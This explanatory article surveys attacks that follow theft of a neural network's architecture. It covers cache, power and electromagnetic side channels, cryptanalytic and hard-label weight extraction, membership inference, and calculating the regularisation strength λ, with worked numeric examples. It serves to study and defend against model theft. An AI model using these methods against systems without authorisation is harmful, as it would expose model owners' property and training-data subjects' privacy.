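# What an attacker can do with a stolen neural network architecture: inferring training settings, inferring data and crafting transferable adversarial examples

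## What a stolen architecture reveals and what it leaves secret

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its architecture is the layout of those layers: their types, sizes, order and connections. Many companies sell access to a network but keep its architecture confidential, and since about 2018 security researchers have found various ways to recover it anyway. An attacker who does so still lacks a working model, because the numbers learned in training remain secret. Researchers worry about the leak mainly because it might make other attacks possible. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) named four: extracting the learned numbers, inferring a training setting, finding out whether a given record was in the training data, and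 crafting inputs that fool the network.

### Architecture, weights, training settings and training data

Suppose a bank runs a small network that reads handwritten digits on cheques. The network receives a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. A convolutional layer slides eight filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter, which gives eight grids of 26 by 26 numbers. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero. A pooling layer keeps the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the grids to 13 by 13. A fully connected layer combines the resulting 1,352 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and the network outputs the digit with the highest score.

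That short description is the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, define an architecture as the ordered sequence of layer types, dimensions and structural settings. In their notation, the convolutional part of the bank's network is (Conv, 3, 1, Valid, 8, MaxPool, 2, 2). The entries give, in order, the layer type, the filter width, the step by which the filter moves, the padding around the image ("Valid" means none), the number of filters, and the pooling type, window and step.

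The weights are the numbers inside the filters and on the connections of the last layer. Each of the eight filters has nine weights plus an offset, so the convolutional layer holds 80 numbers. The last layer holds 1,352 × 10 weights plus ten offsets, or 13,530 numbers, which brings the total to 13,610. The architecture determines how many numbers there are, but not their values. A second bank could use the same architecture, train it on its own cheques and get 13,610 different numbers.

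Training settings are the choices that govern how the bank arrives at its weights. Training usually searches for the weights w that make the following quantity as small as possible on the training data D:

error(w, D) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The number λ is the regularisation strength. A larger λ penalises large weights more heavily, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples. Other training settings include the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). The bank could change any of these and still deploy a network with the same layout.

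The training data are the cheque images with their correct digits. They shape the weights and therefore the model's answers, but the architecture reveals little about the data. Ten outputs suggest ten classes and the first layer suggests the image size, yet two banks with no customers in common can use identical architectures.

Papers in this field often use the word "hyperparameter" in ways that blur the line between architecture and training settings. The word generally means a choice that training does not adjust, which covers both the number of layers and λ. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) defines a hyperparameter as a parameter external to the model and gives the number of layers as its example. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) uses "hyper-parameters" as another name for the architecture. Duddu and colleagues put depth, filter size and regularisation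 into a single set. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model theft, separates architecture from training hyperparameters in its taxonomy, but earlier gives the architecture as an example of a training hyperparameter.

Papers on hyperparameter theft use the word "hyperparameter" for different things. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 99.60% for recovering hyperparameters from a processor's power readings, but these are items such as the number of filters in a layer. Wang and Gong's 2018 hyperparameter-stealing attack targets λ, and *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) points out that this attack cannot extract an architecture. Specialists confuse the meanings too. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Xiang and colleagues as a case of leaking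 training hyperparameters, although according to *DeepTheft* that study recovered architectures from the power use of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

### What the attacker can see

Oliynyk and colleagues use the usual definitions, in which an attacker with white-box access knows both the architecture and the weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and anything in between is grey-box access. Duddu and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm as well.

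A stolen architecture gives the attacker a kind of grey-box access in which they know the network's layout but not its weights. For the cheque reader, the attacker can write out the complete formula that the network computes, but 13,610 values in it are unknown. Without those values, the attacker can't calculate the network's answer to even one cheque. They also can't calculate its gradients, which measure how much a score, or the training error, would change after a tiny change to one pixel or one weight. Many attacks need gradients because they show which small changes have the largest effect.

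An attacker who knows the architecture may or may not be able to query the model. The bank might return all ten scores, only the top-scoring digit, or nothing at all to outsiders. Hong and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to get malware past a detector on someone else's machine without querying it, because every test file placed there risks discovery. The attacker learns the detector's architecture by passive observation, trains a similar detector on public collections of malware and harmless software, and does the rest of the work offline.

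The similar detector in that example is a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses in place of the target to craft adversarial examples, inputs with slight changes that cause a misclassification. The attacker knows the surrogate's weights and so can compute its gradients. A shadow model, by contrast, is one that the attacker trains on known data to learn how models respond to records inside and outside their training sets. Some authors use these names differently. Oliynyk and colleagues prefer "substitute model" for a stolen copy, and Chaudhuri and colleagues at one point call such a copy a shadow model.

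### How architectures become known

An attacker often doesn't need to steal an architecture, because developers publish many designs and other firms reuse them. Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing in 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today, observes that most practical applications run some version of an existing model, such as GPT or Llama, so recovering the architecture often means detecting which model it is. An informed guess may be enough, and an insider who can open the model's configuration file can read the architecture there.

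An attacker can also infer a network's architecture from its answers to queries alone. Hong and colleagues describe an approach by Oh and colleagues, who trained a large set of candidate networks and then another model that predicts a network's architecture from its answers. Preparing 10,000 candidates from one family of very small networks took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). Liu and colleagues' attack instead finds inputs at which a single unit of the network switches on or off, and uses the outputs nearby to compute a vector proportional to that unit's weights. In a convolutional layer, the vector is zero except over the patch of pixels that the filter covers, so the shape of the patch reveals the filter's width. The attack therefore obtains partial information about the weights first and derives the architecture from it. It exactly recovered the architecture of every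 network they tested, whether the target returned full scores or only a label, though the networks were small.

Most research on architecture theft concerns side channels, which are by-products of a computation such as its running time or power use. They leak the architecture because it determines how much work the hardware does and in what order. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, group the leaks by source: the processor's cache (a small, fast memory that programs on the same chip may share), main-memory traffic, timing, power, electromagnetic emissions, and the switching of a GPU between users. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) divides them more broadly into leaks that software can observe and leaks that come from the hardware's physical behaviour. To attack the bank, someone would need a program on the same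 server for the first kind or an instrument near it for the second.

Yan and colleagues used the cache to infer the sizes of the matrices that a network multiplies. Common software carries out a convolution as a multiplication of two matrices, and the layer determines their sizes. In the cheque reader, the filters form a matrix of 8 rows and 9 columns. There is one input channel, so the filter width is √(9/1) = 3. An attacker who learns the matrix sizes can work backwards like this through the whole network. For VGG, a well-known family of image classifiers, Yan and colleagues cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16. For the variant VGG-16, Mohammadi and colleagues give a starting figure of 5.4 × 10¹² and the same final figure of 16. The starting figure depends on which designs are counted as possible, so the final figure is more informative.

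Hong and colleagues also used the shared cache, but observed which functions of the machine-learning software the target called. One run of the target was enough to reconstruct two large published networks. Running time alone reveals less. Duddu and colleagues used it to estimate the number of layers, then searched automatically for a network of that depth that imitated the target. The resulting network came within 5% of the target's test accuracy, but similar accuracy does not establish that the two layouts match.

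Memory traffic can reveal a network's layout even when the hardware encrypts everything it stores. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how Hua and colleagues attacked a specialised chip, using the pattern of reads and writes to find where one layer ended and the next began.

Gao and colleagues report some of the highest scores for attacks that use power readings. They trained their attack on 10,000 architectures from popular families and tested it on 1,152 others. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, measured by how many edits would turn the recovered sequence into the true one. The attacker only needed to run a program in a container (an isolated software environment) on the same server, without physical access.

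Recent work has moved to GPUs and to transformers, the design behind current language models. Chaudhuri and colleagues used power and temperature readings that ordinary users can access on NVIDIA's GPUs. They identified a language model's family with 89% accuracy on average, then distinguished the variants within two families without error. The test covered only eight public language models from four families, and the method could not have correctly identified an architecture outside that list.

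In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked up electromagnetic emissions from five consumer GPUs at distances of up to 6 metres, including through walls, and used them to reconstruct architectures that were new to their system. The system identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and the settings of individual layers, such as filter sizes, with 94.0%. Earlier attacks of this sort needed a sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power line.

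Attackers can sometimes recover weights from physical traces too. Batina and colleagues showed this on microcontrollers, and *Kraken* (2026) showed it on GPUs, but Rakin judges that no existing side channel recovers the weights of large models at scale. Because architectures are easier to steal than weights, the case where an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights deserves separate study.

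### How much the architecture adds

Papers on architecture theft tend to present the follow-on attacks as consequences of the leak. Yan and colleagues write that extracting weights, inferring membership in the training set and stealing the regularisation term all require the architecture. This is a fair description of the methods published by 2018, but an attacker without the architecture might still succeed with another method, or with the same method and a guessed architecture. For instance, Liu and colleagues extracted small networks without knowing the architecture beforehand, although Xiao and colleagues call it a prerequisite for weight extraction.

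Duddu and colleagues list membership inference among the attacks that a known architecture enables, but their own attack can use it before the attacker knows the architecture. The attack needs data to train its imitation of the target, and membership inference is one of the two ways they suggest for collecting it. The attacker submits records and keeps those that the target classifies with very high confidence.

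What one would like to know about each attack is how much better the attacker does with the architecture than without it, all else equal. Write R for everything else the attacker has, including data, queries, computing power and the attack method. Then

gain from the architecture = success(true architecture, R) − success(best available guess, R)

Few studies report attack success both with and without the stolen architecture. Chaudhuri and colleagues built surrogates from their leaked information and used them to craft adversarial examples against two image-classifying transformers. The examples succeeded 93% of the time on average. The experiment didn't test surrogates with a different architecture, so the leak could account for most of that success or almost none of it.

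Xiao and colleagues describe comparing a surrogate that has the extracted architecture with one that has a randomly selected architecture. A competent attacker without the leak would instead pick a well-known design suited to the task, or try several. Compared with that approach, the stolen architecture would probably give a smaller gain.

A stolen architecture may save an attacker effort without raising the final success rate. An attacker who would otherwise spend 40 GPU-days on candidate networks benefits from the leak even if both routes lead to the same success rate. A comparison that limits both attackers to the same computing time would show this benefit, which unlimited time would hide. Side channels also tend to leak more than the architecture. If the power trace that exposes the layout also carries information about the image under analysis, part of the success of an attack on that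 image comes from the trace rather than from knowing the architecture.

Mohammadi and colleagues reproduce a rating in which a stolen architecture is less useful than stolen weights for membership inference and for model inversion, the reconstruction of data from a model's outputs or internals. The rating is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits what the published methods require. Hong and colleagues note that Wang and Gong's attack on λ needs the weights and the training data, and Oliynyk and colleagues add that a black-box attacker would first have to extract the architecture and the weights. Yan and colleagues describe a form of membership inference with shadow models that needs only synthetic data, the target model's outputs and the record being tested.

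For recovering live inputs from hardware, requirements differ by method. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one that needs both architecture and weights, and another that needs neither and simply learns to match emissions to classes of input, with about 88% accuracy on handwritten digits. In their usual forms, the follow-on attacks need the following besides the architecture:

| Follow-on attack | Target's weights | Target's training data | Similar data | Queries to the target | Gradients | Physical traces |
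|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a working copy | No | No | Yes, or synthetic inputs | Yes | Of the copy | No |
| Inferring λ by Wang and Gong's method | Yes | Yes | No | Only to extract the weights first | Of the training objective | No |
| Inferring the optimiser or batch size from answers (architecture not required) | No | No | Yes, to train many example models | Yes | No | No |
| Membership inference with shadow models | No | No | Yes, or synthetic records | Yes | No | No |
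| Reconstructing training records by model inversion | In some versions | No | In some versions | In versions that use outputs | In versions that use weights | No |
| Recovering live inputs from hardware | In some versions | No | In some versions, for calibration | In some versions, for calibration | No | Yes |
| Crafting transferable adversarial examples | No | No | Yes | Optional | Of the surrogate | No |

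## How an architecture becomes a working copy of the model

An attacker who knows only the architecture of the bank's cheque reader has a formula with 13,610 unknown parameters. Most follow-on attacks need a network that runs, so the attacker has to find values for these parameters. They could train the architecture on similar data, such as digits from other people's cheques, or send images to the bank's model and train on its outputs. They could also treat the parameters as unknowns in a system of equations and solve for them.

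### Training a copy

Training on similar data requires no contact with the target. The attacker collects labelled images of digits, sets the architecture's weights to random numbers and trains the model as usual. With good data, the result may read cheques about as well as the bank's model, but it will make different mistakes. Its weights will also differ, as they would even if the bank retrained its model on its own cheques from a new random start.

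Training on the target's outputs makes the copy behave more like the target. The attacker sends the target unlabelled images and uses its outputs as training labels. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish two ways to score the result. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, whether or not that label is correct. If the bank's model and the copy each read 90% of cheques correctly, they could agree on as few as 80%, because they might misread different cheques. Accuracy matters to someone who wants a free cheque reader, while someone who wants to test attacks on the copy before trying them on the bank's model needs fidelity.

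An attacker can copy an image classifier by querying it with pictures from outside its task, as Orekondy and colleagues showed in Knockoff Nets. Copies trained on the target's original data still did better, and Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that similar data can be crucial when the task is complex. Attackers with no suitable images can generate them. The MAZE attack trains a generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree most. It worked better, and with far fewer queries, when the attacker also had a small sample of the original training data.

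Neither kind of training requires the true architecture. The copy only has to accept the same inputs and return the same kind of output, and Oliynyk and colleagues note in their survey that its architecture usually differs from the target's. Orekondy and colleagues' copies performed well despite such a mismatch, and a study by He and colleagues found the same for classifiers built on BERT, a language model. Shi and colleagues used neural networks to copy simpler kinds of classifier, and simpler classifiers to copy neural networks. The architecture does have some influence, as several studies in the survey found that the copy should be at least as deep or complex as the target.

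This evidence contradicts the claim that an attacker must know the architecture to get a working copy. The attacker could learn from a leak how large a network to train, but could also just choose a large one. For the cheque reader, a published digit classifier with a few extra layers would probably be enough.

### Solving for the weights

The architecture matters more when the attacker wants the weights themselves. Take a single unit with two inputs and no activation function:

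f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker knows this form but not the values of w₁, w₂ and b. They query (0, 0) and get 5, so b = 5. They query (1, 0) and get 7, so w₁ = 2. They query (0, 1) and get 2, so w₂ = −3. Now they can calculate the unit's output for any input.

Because the attacker knew the unit's form, they knew how many unknowns to solve for and which equation linked them to each answer. Suppose the unit also contained a term c·x₁x₂. That term is zero for all three queries, so the same answers fit every value of c. An attacker who assumed the simpler form would predict 22 for the input (10, 1), but the real answer is 22 + 10c.

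Tramèr and colleagues used this approach in 2016 against logistic regression, which passes a linear unit's output through a fixed curve, and against small neural networks. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the attack took one to four queries per weight, and the queries could be meaningless numbers.

Deeper networks with ReLU are much harder to recover. A single hidden unit now contributes v × max(0, w·x + b), where v is the weight on its output. Wherever the ReLU returns zero, the unit gives the same output for every query, so the attacker learns nothing about w. Different weights can also produce the same answers. If the attacker doubles w and b and halves v, or reorders the units in a layer, no answer changes. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, therefore compare recovered weights with the originals only after matching up the units and allowing for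 differences of scale.

Cryptanalytic extraction, which borrows its methods from codebreaking, makes use of the point where a ReLU switches. The network is linear between such points. Suppose x is an input at which exactly one first-layer unit is about to switch. The attacker takes a small step δ in both directions and computes

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x) = g × |w·δ|

where g is an unknown constant. The other units behave linearly near x, so their contributions cancel. By trying steps along different pixels and combinations of pixels, the attacker obtains w up to a constant multiple. The overall sign is still missing, because w and −w give the same result, and the sign decides on which side of the switching point the unit is active. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate what the second layer receives and repeat the procedure there.

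### How far extraction had got by 2026

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this attack in 2020 for fully connected ReLU networks. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the number of queries was manageable, but the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of units in a layer. A layer of 16 units has 65,536 possible combinations of signs, and a layer of 128 has more than 10³⁸. The attack still needed many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues put the number at about 312 per weight for a network with 210 weights, falling to 12 per weight for networks with tens of thousands.

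Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential search in 2024 and applied their method to a network with 1.2 million weights, but that figure overstates the progress. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that attacks of this kind could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, and presented improvements that allowed complete extraction of deeper networks. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic remained the main obstacle, since an error in one layer distorts all the attacker's calculations for the next.

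All of this assumes that the target returns its full scores. If the bank returns only the top digit, the attacker can't measure slopes but can still find images on the border between two digits, such as a shape that turns from a 3 into an 8 after a tiny change. The border consists of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches, so the attacker can work out the weights from the bends. Carlini and colleagues published a version of this attack in 2025 whose running time was supposed to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that it doesn't always do so, because some units are active for almost every input and the chance of seeing one switch shrinks exponentially with depth. To get around this, they inferred such a unit's weights from its effect on the next layer.

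*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), by the same researchers, reports what they describe as the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. An earlier demonstration used a network whose weights did not come from training. Much of the advance came from a new way to find signs, which reuses data the attacker has already collected. In a test with exact information about the earlier layers, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older method on the same data.

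Their targets classified small greyscale images of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The smaller network has 13,546 weights and offsets, almost the same number as the cheque reader. The attack recovered every unit except those that are never or almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures.

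The number of queries rose steeply with depth, from about 5 billion for four hidden layers to about 106 billion for six, although the two extra layers add only 544 weights and offsets. At a thousand queries per second, the smaller attack would take two months and the larger one more than three years. The attacker also had to know the architecture and be able to submit arbitrary numbers as inputs, and the target had to compute with high precision.

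Extraction takes far fewer queries when the model returns full scores. Liu and colleagues' attack, which recovers both the architecture and the weights of small convolutional networks, needed about 1.5 million queries for one such network. About 214,000 of these identified the architecture, but the attacker would have needed them anyway to recover the weights, so knowing the architecture in advance would have saved very few queries. The attacker needs the architecture by the time they solve the equations, but for networks this small they can get it from the same queries.

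Researchers have also studied extraction attacks on transformers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers one component in isolation and describes an earlier attack that reconstructed a language model's final matrix, up to a change of coordinates, from the probabilities a public interface returned. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) covers a whole block and cites work on transformers with several layers, whereas a large language model has dozens of blocks.

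### Matching answers and matching weights

Biswas and colleagues show that a copy can agree with the target without having its weights, and that recovering most of the weights may not produce a copy that agrees. They combined extraction with training on the target's labels, and gave their program privileged access to the target's gradients, internal values and true weights. This access makes their experiments unrealistic as attacks, but it allowed them to compare agreement directly with weight recovery.

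In one network that sorted artificial clusters of points, the program recovered the direction of the weights for 139 of 256 hidden units, and the copy agreed with the target on 100% of the evaluation inputs. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), the program recovered 807 of 832 directions, but the copy agreed with the target on 58% of the inputs.

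The task that produced the perfect score was too easy to tell the methods apart, since a copy trained on labels alone also reached 100%. When Biswas and colleagues tested the extracted copy on inputs spread more widely than the original data, agreement fell to 43%. On the CIFAR-10 network, training on labels alone gave 53% agreement, so the recovered directions added only about five percentage points, even with the privileged access.

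The kind of copy an attacker needs depends on the attack. To craft transferable adversarial examples, they need a surrogate whose outputs change in similar ways to the target's when the input changes, but its weights can be completely different. Shadow models for membership inference don't have to copy the target's weights either.

Some forms of membership inference and reconstruction look for traces of private records in the target model. A copy trained on the target's answers is a poor substitute in these attacks, because it was not trained on the private records and can only contain information about them that the answers revealed.

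Wang and Gong's attack on λ needs the actual weights, including their scale. If a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, their squares add up to 13. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 leaves the network's answers the same but raises the sum to 18.25. Training penalises that sum, so a copy whose answers all match the original's could still give the wrong λ.

### A copy from a released dataset

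The Information Revelation Attack is designed to approximate the target's weights without querying the target. In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider an owner who keeps the training data private but publishes a synthetic replacement made by dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a small one that trains a model almost as well. Many recent distillation methods produce synthetic images such that training on them moves a network's weights along nearly the same path as training on the real data. The published images therefore carry information about how the private model's weights changed during training.

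The attacker first trains a network on the published images and records its training error after each of 100 passes through the data. The shape of this error curve depends on the distillation method and architecture that the owner used. Chen and colleagues produced 10,000 curves from five methods and four architectures, then trained a classifier to identify the combination behind each curve. In most tests it chose correctly among the 20 combinations over 75% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It could not have identified an architecture outside those four.

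Next the attacker trains a local model with the inferred architecture on the published images. They can inspect every layer of this model, and they train a second classifier on its internal values to decide whether a record was in the private dataset. On CIFAR-10 the classifier reached up to 94% accuracy on a balanced set of members and non-members. When it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, it identified up to 78% of members. In one comparison, removing the internal values cut the share of members identified at that error rate from 53% to 3%.

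In the last stage, an image generator guided by the local model produces pictures meant to resemble the private data. For CIFAR-10, a model trained on the real data assigned up to 95% of these pictures to the intended class. However, recognisable pictures of the right class are not necessarily copies of private records.

The membership figures also call for caution. Chen and colleagues used 80% of the original training images for distillation and took their "members" from the other 20%, so the published images could hardly contain traces of those members. If the non-members came from the separate collection that served as auxiliary data, the classifier may have learned to tell the two collections apart rather than to detect membership.

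It is also doubtful that the local model has weights similar to the owner's, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They prove that two networks with the same architecture and the same starting weights stay close when they train on nearly identical data. After t steps, the distance between their weights is at most

((1 + c)ᵗ − 1) × δ

where δ limits how far matching inputs in the two datasets differ, and c depends on the learning rate and the network. This helps explain why similar synthetic datasets produce similar error curves. But the attacker doesn't know the owner's starting weights, and a small synthetic dataset is not a slightly altered version of the private one. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

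Using the owner's architecture for the local model gave no visible advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiments, though they tested this only by accident. In the later stages, they always used ResNet18, a common image classifier, as the local model, whatever the owner had used. With one distillation method and the largest synthetic datasets, the attack identified 74.8% of members when the owner had also used ResNet18 and 77.6% when the owner had used AlexNet, an older and quite different design. The attacker could apparently have skipped the first stage. However, the attack depends on the published dataset, which most model owners never release.

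### When one attack helps another

The Information Revelation Attack is a chain in which each stage is supposed to prepare the next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, measured the benefit of such combinations by running attacks alone and then with help from another attack. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, they report these accuracies:

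| Main attack | Supporting attack | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a hidden attribute of a record | Estimating how common the attribute is in the training data | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference, with a shadow model | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Estimating how common an attribute is in the training data | Adversarial examples | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Membership inference, with part of the training data | Estimating how common an attribute is in the training data | 63.1% | 66.9% |

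The gain depends on whether the supporting attack supplies something the main attack lacks. Adversarial examples help membership inference because members and non-members tend to need different amounts of noise before the model's prediction changes, which gives the attacker a signal besides the model's scores. In the first row, the attacker uses the estimate to build a balanced set of examples for training the main attack. In the last row, the attacker uses the estimate only to adjust existing results, which adds less than four points.

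The study excludes model stealing because a stolen copy turns a black box into a white box, so it doesn't measure how much a copy would help an attacker. It notes that much research on black-box attacks assumes the attacker knows the architecture and uses it to build shadow models. An attacker who steals the architecture would meet that assumption, but the published success rates already include the benefit of knowing it.

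## Inferring the regularisation strength and other training settings

An attacker can learn nothing about the regularisation strength λ from the architecture of the bank's cheque reader, and little about the optimiser, the learning rate or the batch size (how many records the network processes before each update of its weights). The attacker has to infer these settings from the weights or the model's answers, because training changes both.

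Finding good settings takes a lot of computation, which is one reason owners keep them confidential. Owners commonly choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate value, the owner splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Seven candidates therefore require 35 training runs before the final one. An attacker may also want the settings to train realistic shadow models for membership inference.

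### Solving for λ

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to calculate λ from a trained model. They write the quantity that training minimises as

L(w) + λ × R(w)

where L is the training error and R is the penalty. The sum of squared weights is called an L2 penalty, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values instead.

At a minimum, no small change to any weight can lower this total, so its gradient is zero. Write b for the gradient of the error and a for the gradient of the penalty, both at the final weights. Then

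b + λa = 0

The training data pull each weight in one direction, and the penalty pulls it back equally hard. The attacker can calculate the first pull from the data, and the second except for the factor λ.

Each weight gives one equation, and all of the equations share a single unknown. Any weight for which a isn't zero would be enough on its own, since λ = −b/a. In practice, training stops slightly short of the minimum and the equations disagree a little. Wang and Gong therefore used least squares, which picks the λ that makes the sum of the squared entries of b + λa as small as possible. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

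λ̂ = −(aᵀb) / (aᵀa)

where aᵀb means multiplying matching entries of a and b and adding up the results. The hat marks an estimate.

The same approach works for an L1 penalty, except that the attacker leaves out weights of exactly zero, where the penalty has no gradient. If the owner used an L1 and an L2 penalty together, each with its own λ, the attacker solves for both λs at once. The attacker doesn't have to use every layer of a neural network, and Wang and Gong used only the weights leading to the output. In the cheque reader, those weights would supply 13,520 equations for one unknown.

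In Wang and Gong's derivation, each equation comes from a different weight and depends on the whole training set. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* instead describes the equations as coming from different input points. The attack is more demanding than this description suggests, because the attacker can't solve for λ from a few chosen inputs.

### A worked example

Take a model with two weights and no offset, which predicts a label as w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2. The owner has four training records:

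| Record | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The owner uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus an L2 penalty:

(2 − 2w₁)² + (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + (2 − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero and dividing by two gives

5w₁ − 5 + λw₁ = 0
2w₂ − 3 + λw₂ = 0

With λ = 1, the weights are w₁ = 5/6 and w₂ = 1.

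Now suppose an attacker has the weights and the four records but not λ. The error part of the two equations gives b = (5 × 5/6 − 5, 2 × 1 − 3) = (−5/6, −1). The penalty part gives a = (5/6, 1). So

λ̂ = (25/36 + 1) / (25/36 + 1) = 1

which is exactly right.

An attacker who knows only the architecture has a formula with two parameters whose values are unknown. Training on the same records would set them to 1 and 1.5 with λ = 0, and to about 0.56 and 0.5 with λ = 4. The attacker cannot infer λ from the formula alone, because the formula is the same for every value of λ.

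The weights aren't enough without the training data either. If the labels had been 5/3, 5/6, 1 and 1, training with λ = 0 would have produced the same weights, 5/6 and 1. Approximate data can also mislead the attacker. If they think the first label is 3 rather than 2, they estimate λ at about 1.98, almost twice the true value. A single wrong label matters far less among thousands of records, but an attacker who uses other people's cheques instead of the bank's has replaced every record.

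The attacker must also know which objective function the owner minimised. Wang and Gong point out that logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine (another kind of classifier) with a different λ could produce identical weights. Nobody could then tell from the weights and data which method or λ the owner had used.

Weights stolen from a ReLU network through queries lack the true scale that the formula needs, but an L2 penalty may let an attacker recover it. At an exact minimum with this penalty, the squares of the weights entering a ReLU unit must have the same sum as the squares of the weights leaving it. Otherwise, rescaling the unit could reduce the penalty without changing the network's outputs. For instance, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 can't be a minimum, because changing both to √6 would lower the sum of squares from 13 to 12. An attacker could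 therefore rescale every unit until the two sums match, and then apply the formula. This follows from the mathematics, but Wang and Gong's experiments don't test it, because their networks used a smooth activation function whose units can't be rescaled in this way.

### How well the attack worked

Wang and Gong tested the attack on six public datasets, ranging from 100 records with 4 features to 45,210 records with 16. They trained models with seven values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and measured the error of each estimate as a share of the true value. The error was below 0.01% for the regression methods. Ridge regression gave the best results because a direct formula yields its exact weights. The estimates were somewhat less precise for logistic regression and support vector machines, which rely on a search that ends near the minimum.

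They also attacked neural networks with a single hidden layer and again reported accurate estimates.

Two theorems explain the pattern. If the weights are an exact minimum, the estimate is exact. If they differ from the nearest minimum by a small Δw, the error in λ̂ is approximately proportional to Δw, plus terms that depend on its square. Wang and Gong checked this by shifting one weight of a ridge regression, and the error grew in proportion to the shift at first and then faster.

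The attack still worked on regression and classification models when the attacker had to steal the weights first, using the equation-solving method of Tramèr and colleagues. These experiments used two of the smaller datasets, where stealing the weights is easy and precise.

The attacker they had in mind was a paying customer. Some cloud services train a model on data that the customer uploads and choose λ by a confidential method. The customer already has the training data and knows the type of model, and so meets the requirements that would stop most outsiders. The customer saves money by letting the service choose λ on a small sample, calculating that λ, and then paying for a single training run on all the data.

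Wang and Gong tried this on Amazon Machine Learning with a logistic regression model and compared three ways of getting it:

| Method | Cost | Difference in accuracy from full training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose λ and train on all the data | $1.02 | – |
| Choose λ and train on 15% of the data | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Choose λ on 3% of the data, steal it, then train on all the data | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The differences are relative, so if the full model were right 90% of the time, a 0.92% difference would be less than one percentage point. Stealing the weights took 200 queries and cost two cents. The λ in this test came from SigOpt, a tuning service that worked with Amazon's platform, so the experiment didn't reveal a secret Amazon method.

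The theft was also probably unnecessary. The 3% sample contained fewer than 700 records, so a customer could have run cross-validation on it with a laptop. Wang and Gong acknowledge that their strategy only helps users who lack the computing power or expertise to do this. The strategy would matter more with very large datasets, where even a small sample takes a lot of computation to process. In a simulation with 1% of the 45,210-record dataset, it was around 15 times faster than full training and gave almost the same accuracy.

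### Rounding the weights

Because errors in the weights become errors in λ̂, an owner can try to hide λ by rounding the weights before releasing them. In the worked example, rounding to one decimal place changes 5/6 to 0.8 and leaves 1.0 as it is. The attacker then calculates b = (−1, −1) and a = (0.8, 1), which gives

λ̂ = 1.8 / 1.64 ≈ 1.10

A change of 4% in one weight has produced an error of 10% in λ. For ridge regression, the error is approximately

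−(cᵀΔw) / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where each entry of c is the sum, over all records, of one feature times the label. In the example, c = (5, 3) and the formula predicts an error of 0.098, very close to the actual one.

Rounding protects λ better with an L2 penalty than with an L1 penalty because the L2 estimate involves dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Trained weights are often small, so this sum tends to be small, and dividing by it magnifies the rounding error. With an L1 penalty, each non-zero weight adds 1 to the divisor, however small the weight is. For a model with 100 weights of 0.1 each, the divisor is 1 with an L2 penalty and 100 with an L1 penalty.

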